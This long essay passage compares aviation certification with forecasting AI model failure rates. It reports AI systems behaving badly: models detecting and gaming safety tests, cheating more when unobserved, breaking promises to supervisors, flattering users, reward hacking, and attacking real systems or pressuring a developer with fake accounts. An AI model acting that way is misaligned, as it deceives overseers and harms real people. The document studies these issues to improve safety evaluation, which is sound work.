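A developer who tried this on an AI model might start with broad functions, such as answering questions or writing code. These are too vague to assess, because nobody can say how serious a failure of "answering questions" would be. Narrower functions, such as working out a child's dose of a painkiller, are easier to assess, but there are far too many of them. If the developer sorted requests by 1,000 subjects, 100 kinds of task and 50 kinds of user, the list would have 5 million entries. At an hour each, one person working full time would need about 2,500 years to assess them.

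AI agents could greatly speed up the work of listing hazards, so labor isn't the main obstacle. The harder problem is knowing when the list is complete, since people will find new uses for the model after its release.

Records of how people used earlier models would help the developer list hazards. If the 10,000 most common uses made up 99% of prompts, the developer could assess those. But at 2.5 billion prompts a day, the remaining 1% would be 25 million prompts a day, and these unusual uses might be the most dangerous.

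It might be better to list failures instead of functions. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots about windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complex, but its failures fall into three types: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear. A similar list for an AI model could be nearly complete: the model gives wrong information, refuses a request it should carry out, carries out one it should refuse, or takes an action that nobody authorized.

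However, it wouldn't show the developer how severe each failure is. Misleading information about windshear reaches a pilot who relies on it to fly safely. A chatbot could mislead anyone about anything, which is Khlaaf's objection to assessing a system without a defined use. The developer could classify each failure by the worst harm it could plausibly do, but then nearly all of them would count as catastrophic, and even recipes and jokes would have to meet the one-in-a-billion target. If the developer used the typical harm instead, prescriptions would get the lenient target that suits recipes.

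Even with a severity class, the developer would need to know how often people use the model for each purpose. Suppose lawyers start using it for something nobody foresaw, and 30 of them report serious errors. The failure rate is 3% if they have used it this way 1,000 times, but one in a million if they have done so 30 million times. The developer may be able to find the number of uses in its records later, but that number doesn't exist before release, when a forecast would be most useful.

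The FAA has faced a small version of this problem with some evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting. People might have to leave an aircraft in so many different circumstances that the agency couldn't define scenarios for calculating the risk from this equipment. It exempts the equipment from the probability targets and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. An AI developer could do something similar, but the right features are harder to choose for a general-purpose system than for a light.

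### A model with one job

The method works much better for an AI system confined to one task, such as checking a hospital's prescriptions for dangerous doses. Such a system can miss a dangerous dose, flag a safe one or stop working. A missed dose could kill a patient, while a false alarm mostly wastes a pharmacist's time, though too many would lead pharmacists to ignore the system. Failure rates can be calculated per prescription.

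Suppose the hospital handles 500,000 prescriptions a year, of which 500 have a dangerous dose. If the system misses 2% of these and a pharmacist catches 95% of those misses, a dangerous dose will reach a patient about once every two years. If the pharmacist has come to trust the system and catches only half, it will happen five times a year. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones and decide whether the risk was acceptable.

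The system could even use a general-purpose model, as long as the software around it accepts only prescriptions and can only approve them or send them to a pharmacist. The model may have other abilities, but the software would prevent their use. If the hospital later lets staff type in anything, the list of hazards will no longer cover everything the system can do.

### How aviation regulates machine learning

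Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, and so far they still require a defined function. Europe is ahead of the United States in AI legislation, according to Barr and Imroz (2025) in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI analyzes information without any link to decisions, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 can act under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

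EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, with or without labels, and leave generative AI for a later extension. They therefore do not yet cover today's general-purpose models. The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

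EASA's guidance has moved faster than its rules. Its first roadmap planned guidance on Level 3 for 2028, but in June EASA (2026) released a draft that covers Level 3, systems that learn by trial and error, and large language models. Including large language models in the draft doesn't mean that EASA would approve one for general use. In a paper for other regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant what task the system supports, what the limits of its operating domain (the conditions and tasks for which it was designed and tested) are, and what people should not use it for.

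The draft standard ED-324, from the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE, is intended to supply what DO-178C can't. By Zietsman's account, engineers would show that they had fully described the operating domain instead of writing complete requirements for the software. They would also trace a model back to its training data and put statistical limits on its performance. The first edition is meant for models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so it wouldn't cover a general-purpose model either. EUROCAE aimed to finish it by December 2026.

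The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a plan but imposes no requirements. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed once in service from AI that keeps learning, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It allows for both kinds of AI in principle, but works through the existing approval system, which requires equipment to suit its intended function. A language model could therefore be used in an aircraft only as part of a system with a stated purpose.

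General-purpose models may still have a large role outside the aircraft. EASA says that an AI tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could use a chatbot to draft software, as long as the checks would catch its mistakes. Because the assurance comes from the checks, nobody needs to list everything the chatbot can do.

### Deliberate harm

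Airbus and Boeing exclude sabotage and terrorism from their accident rates, so Boeing's figures don't include the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. The FAA's hazard guidance also excludes sabotage from its definition of external events, which includes lightning and bird strikes. Aviation has separate standards for protecting aircraft systems from attack.

Leaving deliberate attacks out of the definition of an accident makes sense for aircraft, because manufacturers want to know how safe their designs are and can learn little about that from a bombing. It would make much less sense for AI, because people may deliberately use a model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and the developer designed it partly to refuse to help them. A forecaster who copied aviation's definition would leave out some of the worst harms a model could cause.

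Including deliberate harm makes the probabilities much harder to calculate because an attacker, unlike a worn aircraft part, can search for cases where every safeguard fails. Suppose a model has two independent safeguards and each lets through one harmful request in 1,000, so that both fail together once in a million requests. An attacker with software that tries a million different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker can also learn from each failure and tell others what worked, and after that the same request may succeed nearly every time.

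### Working backward from named dangers

Developers can reply that they don't need to list every function. They can name the worst outcomes, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and work backward to what a model would have to do to help cause them. Aviation engineers similarly start from the loss of an aircraft and look for the combinations of failures that could lead to it.

AI developers already use this approach. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, required stronger safeguards for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A threshold like this avoids two of the problems with the full method. The severity is clear, because a biological attack is catastrophic whatever the user's job, and testers can find out whether a model can help without knowing how many people will ask.

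The evidence is most useful when testers have tried hard and the model still can't give meaningful help, because that danger is then small even with a billion users. If the model can help, safety depends on how well its safeguards work and how many people try to get past them, and the threshold doesn't measure either. More capable models will probably cross more of these thresholds, so the approach may become less reassuring, though developers can still use it to see where they need protection.

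A list of hazards also misses dangers that nobody has thought of, as the Comet's engineers missed cabin fatigue. Some harms, such as slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, are too small individually to be listed as catastrophes. Others could arise when an attacker combines the answers to many innocent-looking requests. A developer could add these to its list once someone has thought of them, but it can't tell from the list how many are missing.

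AI also differs from aviation in who decides how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly set the limit and companies have to show that they meet it. AI has relied mainly on thresholds that developers set themselves. Özcan finds these loosely defined, with no mandatory outside oversight to make sure that developers respect them. A developer can also move its own threshold when a new model is about to cross it. The EU's AI Act is adding legal obligations in stages, but it has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one failure in a billion.

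Still, listing specific dangers is probably the best use of hazard analysis for a general-purpose model. Developers can use the list to decide what to test before release and which abilities need safeguards. Forecasters can't use it to estimate the total rate of serious failures, because that rate includes failures from dangers not on the list.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Two teams could estimate how many hazards they have missed by listing a model's hazards separately and comparing the lists, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 200 hazards, the other lists 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so it has probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 300. Together the teams have listed 250, so about 50 are missing. If only 10 hazards were on both lists, the estimated total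 would be 3,000, and the teams would have missed nearly 90% of them. People with similar training tend to think of the same hazards, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low, so the teams should be as different as possible.

A developer could then test the combined list by giving it to an outside body before release, which would check whether each serious incident over the following months was on it. Each entry would have to be specific enough to write a test for, since an entry like "harmful output" would cover everything. If the first 60 serious incidents were all on the list, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 5% of such incidents come from unlisted hazards, at least while people keep using the model in similar ways.

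Developers of single-purpose systems could do the same for comparison. If the lists for general-purpose models did nearly as well over several generations, the lack of a fixed function would matter less than Khlaaf thinks, and forecasters could start to estimate a rate for each hazard. If serious incidents kept involving hazards that weren't on the lists, developers would do better to keep general-purpose models out of dangerous jobs unless someone had defined the task and assessed it separately.

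## Does a test result still hold after release?

Even if a developer could list and test for every hazard, the results would help a forecaster only if the model kept behaving the same way after release. Aircraft mostly keep behaving as they did in testing, because nobody may change an approved design without first checking what the change affects. An AI model can start to behave differently overnight on the same servers. It may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test.

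### The approved configuration

When a regulator certifies an aircraft type, it approves one specific design, including the version of each piece of software. Every aircraft must match that design before it can carry passengers, and the airline must keep it that way. Before changing the design, the applicant must work out what the change could affect. The FAA treats a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to safe flight. All other changes are major, and the applicant must show that the changed aircraft still meets the rules. A ten-year-old wing test can still count today because either the wing is the same or someone has shown that the differences don't matter.

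This protection fails if the people who rely on an old assessment don't hear about the change. Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's new flight-control software to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the increase. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

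The table applies to AI models the three cases in DO-330, the standard for software tools whose expiry rule Zietsman would copy.

| What has changed | What the applicant must do | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the tool's version, requirements, records and surroundings are all the same | Nothing more | A downloaded model that does the same job with the same instructions and tools |
| Only the surroundings | Show that the new surroundings are equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply | The same model connected to a new database |
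| The tool itself | Analyze the effects of the change and requalify whatever it affects | A model that the developer has trained further, even if it keeps its name |

If anything has changed, the applicant, not the regulator, must prove that the old evidence still applies. According to Zietsman, the test is whether the change, whatever its size, affects the relationship between the tool's output and the purpose for which it was approved. A new color scheme for the menus would not, but one altered digit in a formula might.

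AI developers would find the last case the hardest. An engineer who changes one part of an ordinary program can usually trace which functions depend on it and retest only those. But further training adjusts a model's parameters together, so a developer can't be sure that any behavior is unaffected. Under a strict reading of DO-330, developers would have to repeat all the tests for nearly every retrained model.

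The US Food and Drug Administration has a more practical arrangement for medical AI. As Zietsman describes it, a manufacturer says in advance what kinds of change it plans and what performance would require a new application. This suits a product that changes often, because the manufacturer only has to measure the results of a change, not predict every effect. But it works only if the tests measure whatever the change makes worse.

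### Changes to a model already in use

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

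OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. A rule like DO-330's would have required new evidence for the update. OpenAI had new evidence, but it didn't cover the behavior that had changed.

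A developer can also change a model's behavior without changing its parameters. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to code that runs before the model receives a request had brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was active for 16 hours. According to xAI, the underlying language model did not cause the posts, so even a perfect test of that model would not have predicted them.

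Instructions can also lower a failure rate, as OpenAI found when it used them to reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions in Codex. Because instructions can raise or lower the rate, a failure rate describes a model with a particular set of instructions.

Faults in the servers can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

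Such a fault is hard to find because it can leave the overall failure rate almost unchanged. Suppose a model normally fails on 1% of requests, but on 10% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, a change too small to detect in most tests. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 2.4%. A user whose requests keep going to the wrong server sees a 10% failure rate throughout, and may reasonably conclude that the developer has replaced the model.

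The clearest case from 2026 involves a model's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The simulated exercise required breaking into a computer, and the misconfiguration made the same action a real attack.

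Anthropic had trouble finding these incidents afterward. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. If a developer can't easily tell which of its own tests had internet access, an outside forecaster has little chance of knowing which setup produced a published result.

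Testers often deliberately use a setup that differs from the released one. As is standard practice, Anthropic's models ran those cybersecurity tests without the released versions' safeguards. Anthropic also tested how its Claude Opus 5.5 model behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Testers reasonably want to know how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. But a forecaster who wants the failure rate in ordinary use also needs an estimate of how many failures the safeguards prevent.

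Finally, people can change how they use a model. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation got longer. For example, the model might correctly refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. If a developer tests mostly short conversations and people start having longer ones, the failure rate will rise even though the developer has changed nothing.

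Some developers offer dated versions of a model and promise not to change the parameters. A dated version is the closest that hosted AI comes to an approved configuration. It would have protected a customer from the GPT-4o update, but not from Anthropic's server faults, because it runs on the same servers as everything else.

### The same question asked twice

An unchanged model can pass a test and then fail the same test on the next try. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most aviation software gives the same output for the same input in the same state, so an engineer learns little by repeating a test.

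*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for easy questions. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

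Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and different versions of each question. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on that measure. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once on a group of versions and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

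Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time. The effect grows with repeated use. At the same accuracy per step, the model will complete a 50-step job without a mistake about 22% of the time.

The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so the results reflect performance on tasks like counting mugs more than on tasks like drafting letters. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

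One pass on a test is weak evidence for a forecaster. A model that fails a question 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing it on a single try. By the rule of three, testers would have to ask the question about 30 times without a failure to show that the model fails it less than 10% of the time.

### Evaluation awareness

Random variation affects tests and real use alike, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might make the model behave differently in tests than in real use. Aircraft have nothing like it, since a wing under the same load bends by the same amount in a test as in flight. The nearest case in engineering is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2015 US regulators said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.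 But Volkswagen had the software written to do this, whereas AI models learned to recognize tests without anyone programming them to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to iFeng's Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a laboratory called Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had gone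 from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model can raise the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. If it raises the possibility in 90% of its real tasks too, its suspicion barely distinguishes the two. For the model to behave well only in tests, the rate in real use would have to be much lower.

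But the figure does make the test weaker evidence. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, but suspected a test in 960 of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate across all the runs is below about 0.3%. That bound applies if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If its behavior might differ, only the other 40 runs show what it does when it doesn't suspect one, and they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 7%. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, since the model would suspect 96% of them.

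The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model with information about the model's internal workings scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. In 43% of transcripts, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. Without one, nobody knows whether to adjust the test results up or down, or by how much.

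*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the researcher added an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can often guess that it is in such a test without being told, its low cheating rates in other tests may make it look better behaved than it is.

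This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The researcher also tried Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it exploited them. On flaws like these, Fable 5.2 seemed to behave about as badly as Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement was mostly in environments recognizable as traps.

In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a forecaster who relied on the test results would have expected too many failures in real use.

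Hsu and Arnesen think the models may have misunderstood what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

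These results may be compatible if models respond mainly to what they think the tester wants. In the added line, peralice told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test and also that the test measured behavior, which is a strong hint about the purpose. If models do respond this way, the error in a test result could go either way, depending on how well the model guesses what the tester wants, and no single correction would work for every test.

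TMTPost's Chinese report *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a large effect of this kind. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training and trained each on invented documents. The documents led one copy to believe that its grader rewarded finished tasks even if the model lied, and the other to believe that its grader rewarded honesty. Both had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, and then do a task that required editing it. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time, and the second 9%.

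The o3 versions in this research had not yet been through safety training, as 钟钧渤 (2026) notes in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, so the released model may have been much less extreme. The same article reports that the share of cases in which the model remarked that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to do this.

### Bad results are easier to trust than good ones

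A model might behave well in a test to pass it, but it has less reason to misbehave because it is being tested. It could still misbehave because it treats the setting as unreal, and then the failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI had to consider this explanation after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

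In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is fake. That seems right, since a model that wrongly persuades itself it is in a simulation could make the same mistake after release.

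Good results remain harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognized the test. Either could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's weakened sandbox.

Testers mostly detect suspicion by reading the model's written reasoning, which may soon become unreliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that needs to write less may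 also suspect a test without mentioning it, so a figure below 96% for a future model would not necessarily be good news. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast, directly from tests, failures in use that are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. They relied on the fact that a model may refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the share of answers to a prompt that show the unwanted behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. A test that takes one answer per prompt will probably record no failures, but testers who measure these probabilities can see how likely each prompt is to produce one.

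Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow this rule when n is large:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Here C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, although the tester probably saw no failures among the first 1,000 prompts.

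To check the rule, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which converts the probabilities for all the prompts in the sample to a suitable scale and fits a bell curve to them, instead of concentrating on the worst prompts. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 50 means a forecast 50 times too high or too low.

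| Forecast | Average error using the worst prompts | Average error using all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold, from 1,000 tested | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 tested | 20 | 320 |

An average error of a factor of 50 would make a forecast useless for most purposes in aviation, but the errors varied widely. For the most dangerous prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. So the method is usually helpful, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong. The errors do at least lean toward caution, since the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the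 simpler method.

Those tests mostly looked for one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to measure. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer with a telltale keyword as useful instructions, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The experiment required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The researchers also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the sample had made the model choose the bad action. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a real job.

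All the forecasts assume that prompts after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if the prompts differ, though they point out that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT's traffic would require a factor of 2.5 million. The rule might well hold at that scale, but nobody has checked.

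### Tests built from real use

Another way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI described this method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and deleted the model's last reply. They then had a new model write a replacement and counted the failures. Because the prompts came from real users, the new model had fewer clues that it was in a test.

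Deployment simulation could have caught an odd failure in GPT-5.1. A training bug had rewarded the model for using its web browser, so it learned to do sums in the browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. Hardly anyone would think to list this as a hazard, but it showed up in replayed conversations because it was common in ordinary use. OpenAI still uses this approach, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits that deliberately look for bad behavior.

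Replayed conversations show what people asked the old model, but people may give a better one harder or riskier work. Replay also works best for testing a single reply. An agent that takes 200 steps will soon do something its predecessor didn't, and the tester then has to invent how the website or database would have responded. Each invented response gives the model another chance to detect that the responses aren't real.

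Replays also can't show much about very rare failures, but a developer could combine them with the extrapolation method by using the replayed conversations as prompts and fitting the curve to the most dangerous ones. The prompts would then be realistic, unlike the artificial ones in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and the developer could estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the small number of conversations it can replay. Changes after release could still make the forecast wrong.

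### Checking forecasts against use

A developer could settle much of this by publishing a forecast before each release and then checking it. The forecast would give a range for the rate of each kind of failure, such as 0.5% to 1.5% of coding jobs. After release, the developer would judge a random sample of real jobs every week by the same standard as the tests. It would also publish a dated log of every change to the parameters, instructions, tools, filters and servers.

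The pattern of errors would show what had gone wrong. If the failure rate was outside the predicted range from the first day, the tests were probably unrepresentative, perhaps because the model had recognized them. If the rate shifted only when the log recorded a change, the developer could require new evidence for each change, as aviation does. If the rate drifted while the log recorded no changes, people were probably using the model differently. If nine out of ten 90% ranges contained the actual failure rate over several releases, forecasters could start to rely on the tests.

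Running a fixed set of questions every day would catch some unlogged changes. With 1,000 questions and a normal failure rate of 1%, the developer would expect about 10 failures a day and could investigate whenever there were 17 or more. This threshold would catch a doubling of the true rate on the first day nearly four times out of five, and would cause a false alarm about every five weeks. For a failure that normally happens once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need about 100,000 questions a day to get the same detection and false alarm rates.

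Evaluation awareness needs a separate experiment. Testers could compare how often a model suspects a test during real work, when the suspicion is wrong, with how often it suspects one during actual tests. They could then change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same, as peralice did with one line of text, and publish how much each failure rate changes. If the rates stayed about the same across many tasks and several model generations, the 96% figure would have little practical importance. If they changed as much as Fable 5.2's did, forecasters should give little weight to good results from any test the model could recognize.

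## Aviation practices that do not need a stable failure rate

Aviation has several practices for new or changing systems, and forecasters can use them even when the next AI model may fail at a very different rate from the last. Fleet risk estimates and staged entry can produce probabilities that forecasters can use directly, as can precursor monitoring if analysts know what fraction of precursors become accidents. The other practices mostly give earlier warning of problems.

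| Practice | What it gives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk estimate after a first accident | The expected number of further accidents from one fault | How often the fault occurs, and how often people catch it |
| Staged entry into service | A limit on the chance of failure in the next stage | Safe use under the same conditions, and some earlier reason for confidence |
| Precursor monitoring | A warning, or a probability if analysts know how many precursors become accidents | Records of ordinary use |
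| Incident reporting | A warning | People who notice incidents and report them |
| Prospective hazard listing | A warning | Specialists who understand the coming change |
| Resident inspection | A warning | Access to a company's internal records |

### Fleet risk after the first 737 MAX crash

After a first accident, the FAA must decide whether that type of aircraft can keep flying while the manufacturer works on a fix. Its analysts use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many more accidents the fault will cause. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the usual version assumes the fault occurs at random and at a constant rate, whatever the age of the part. So even this practice needs a stable rate, but only for one fault, and analysts can use it on an aircraft type with hardly any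 record.

The inputs in the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* include how often the fault occurs, how likely it is to lead to a given outcome, how many people are exposed and what share of them would die. In simplified form:

expected deaths = number of faults × chance that a fault causes a crash × deaths per crash

The FAA finished a TARAM risk assessment of the 737 MAX's flight-control software on December 3, 2018, five weeks after the first crash and almost four weeks after its emergency directive to crews. According to FlightGlobal, the analysts assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive successfully. They projected 15.4 fatal accidents if Boeing never fixed the software (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* confirms the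 projection of more than 15 crashes and adds an estimate of over 2,900 deaths.

Marco News gives the period as about 45 years, and the committee gives it as 30. Both figures could be right if each aircraft flies for about 30 years and Boeing delivers them over about 15.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the calculation. If 1% of faults cause a crash, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 faults. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the software would wrongly push the nose down about once every 94 aircraft-years. The average crash would kill about 190 people, including about five on the ground for every 100 on board.

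The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes implied only about a 3% chance of another crash before the aircraft were fixed, so it was a weaker reason to ground them than it may seem. The FAA's head told CNBC that the agency had made the forecast to decide how quickly to require a fix, and it expected one by July 2019. If about 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until then, they would be expected to have about 2.9 faults and 0.03 crashes. The form for the FAA's review board, reproduced in a House Transportation Committee hearing record (2020), includes the judgment that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had the new software. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis supported this conclusion.

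The second crash came 14 weeks after the assessment. The implied fault rate seems to have been about right. Between the two crashes the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387, which gives about 113 aircraft-years and 1.2 expected faults, and there was one known fault. That fault destroyed the aircraft, so most of the assessment's error was probably in the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

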